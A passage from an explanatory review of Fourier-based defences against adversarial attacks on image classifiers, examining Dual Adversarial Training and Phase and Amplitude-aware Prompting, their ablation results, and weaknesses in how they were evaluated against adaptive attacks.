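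The network could use only coarse waves, whose phases are harder to change, but it would lose most of the fine detail, and the attacker could put the whole perturbation budget into coarse waves too. In the same idealised image, a perturbation limited to waves with at most three cycles across the frame could still shift the phases of the three-cycle waves by roughly 14°.

The attacker also doesn't need to know that the network uses phase. The phases of an image's Fourier transform change smoothly with its pixels, except where the amplitude is zero. The gradient that FGSM or PGD computes for each pixel therefore includes any effect the pixel has on the loss through the phases.

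### Generating harder amplitudes

Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), a later method by Li and colleagues, combines amplitude changes with full adversarial training. It trains the classifier against a small generator, which takes random numbers and the classifier's scores for an image and produces a new amplitude spectrum. DAT blends this spectrum in a random proportion with the amplitudes of the original image x, and keeps x's phases, to make a recombined image x̂. It then attacks both images with five steps of a PGD-like method. The classifier learns to classify both images correctly and to give the same answer before and after each attack, and for x and x̂. The generator learns to make these tasks as difficult as possible. DAT is meant to make the classifier use phase by continually changing the amplitudes in ways that make them hard to rely on.

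With a ResNet-18, DAT had 51.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and 84.2% on clean images, compared with 47.6% and 82.8% for ordinary PGD training. The other methods in the comparison don't use Fourier spectra to train the network, and the best of them scored 50.5% under attack. DAT led the next-best method by 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 points on Tiny ImageNet.

DAT adds nothing to the classifier at test time, so AutoAttack can use the classifier's gradients directly. This makes the gain more believable than one from a defence that alters the image before classification. The figures are also averages over seven runs.

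It is less clear that the gain comes from phase. Li and colleagues removed parts of DAT one at a time and retrained the ResNet-18:

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recombined images | 82.9% | 52.8% | 49.5% |
| Amplitudes mixed with those of a random image | 83.4% | 55.3% | 49.8% |
| Generated amplitudes without mixing | 81.5% | 55.6% | 50.1% |
| Generated amplitudes with mixing (full DAT) | 84.2% | 57.6% | 51.4% |

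The second row is closest to APR-P. Mixing in another image's amplitudes added 2.6 points under PGD but only 0.3 under AutoAttack, which is within the variation between runs. The generator accounts for nearly all the rest of the gain. It adapts to the classifier to make the training images harder, which might help even if it varied something other than amplitude. Li and colleagues mention earlier work in which moderately hard augmentations improved adversarial training. A generator that adversarially changed colours or shapes would be a useful control.

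The third row also counts against the phase explanation. Replacing the amplitudes completely should increase the network's reliance on phase more than mixing them does, yet it made the network less robust. Li and colleagues conclude that the classifier still needs some of the original amplitude information.

Li and colleagues also offer a theorem that training drives the weights on amplitude features to zero. It resembles the argument for blending amplitudes in domain generalisation and depends on a similar assumption, that amplitude features vary more than phase features across all versions of an image. They justify the assumption by saying that DAT perturbs only the amplitudes. But half of the versions in their proof are attacked images, and their experiments show that attacks change phase a great deal.

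Other improvements to adversarial training have effects as large as DAT's or larger. Moving from a ResNet-18 to the much larger WideResNet-34-10 raised ordinary PGD training from 47.6% to 52.0% under AutoAttack, and DAT from 51.4% to 56.5%. Li and colleagues then added two standard techniques, perturbing the network's weights during training and averaging them over time. With both, DAT reached 58.1%. The best competing method, which doesn't rely on amplitude changes, reached 57.9%, so most of DAT's advantage disappeared. Li and colleagues also describe separate work that improves robustness by adding training images made by image generators.

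### Corrections added at test time

Xu and colleagues leave the network's weights alone and change the image instead. Their method, Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting (PAP), learns two "prompts" for each class, which are patterns of numbers to add to an image's phases and amplitudes. When an image arrives, the network first predicts a label ŷ. PAP then adds the prompts for that label and asks the network again:

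$$x^{p}=\mathcal F^{-1}\left[(A_x+w\,a_{\hat y})\,e^{i(\varphi_x+p_{\hat y})}\right].$$

Here p and a are the phase and amplitude prompts, and w is a learned weight. For an ordinary ResNet-18, w was zero, so PAP used only the phase prompts. For adversarially trained networks, w was about 0.3.

PAP raised an adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.9% to 52.3%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. It raised an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 37.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 87.1%. These gains are much larger than those Chen and colleagues or Li and colleagues found, but the test was much easier. Xu and colleagues treat an attacker who knows the prompts as a separate case, so these attacks apparently targeted the network without the prompts. PAP then altered the attacked image, which may have disrupted a perturbation that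 depends on precise details.

They also blurred the test images to check whether PAP works merely by blurring edges. With the blur and no prompts, the adversarially trained network scored 55.5% under AutoAttack, higher than PAP's 52.3%, though its clean accuracy fell to 78.6%. PAP scored 51.9% when it used the same two prompts for every class, so learning separate prompts for each class made little difference for this network.

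The effect is even stronger with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that only just changes the network's answer, so almost any later change to the image can restore the original answer. PAP raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy under this attack from 0.8% to 66.7%, and blurring alone raised it to 57.8%.

Xu and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which is designed with the defence in mind. It maximises the network's loss after the prompts have changed the image. They retrained PAP to resist this attack, and the ordinary network with PAP then scored 27.9% after 20 steps and 17.6% after 40. The score fell so much with the extra steps that a longer attack would probably lower it further.

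The adversarially trained network with PAP was steadier, scoring 47.9% after 20 steps and 47.0% after 40. But a similar network without prompts scored 46.8% in the phase and amplitude test above, although Xu and colleagues don't name the attack used there. If the two attacks were about equally strong, PAP's seven-point gain almost disappears once the attacker knows about the prompts.

Even this attack favours the defence, because it assumes that PAP always adds the prompts for the correct label. In use, PAP chooses prompts based on the network's first prediction, which the attacker can also influence. A stronger test would first push the network towards a wrong label, so that PAP adds the wrong prompts, and then optimise the perturbation against the resulting image.
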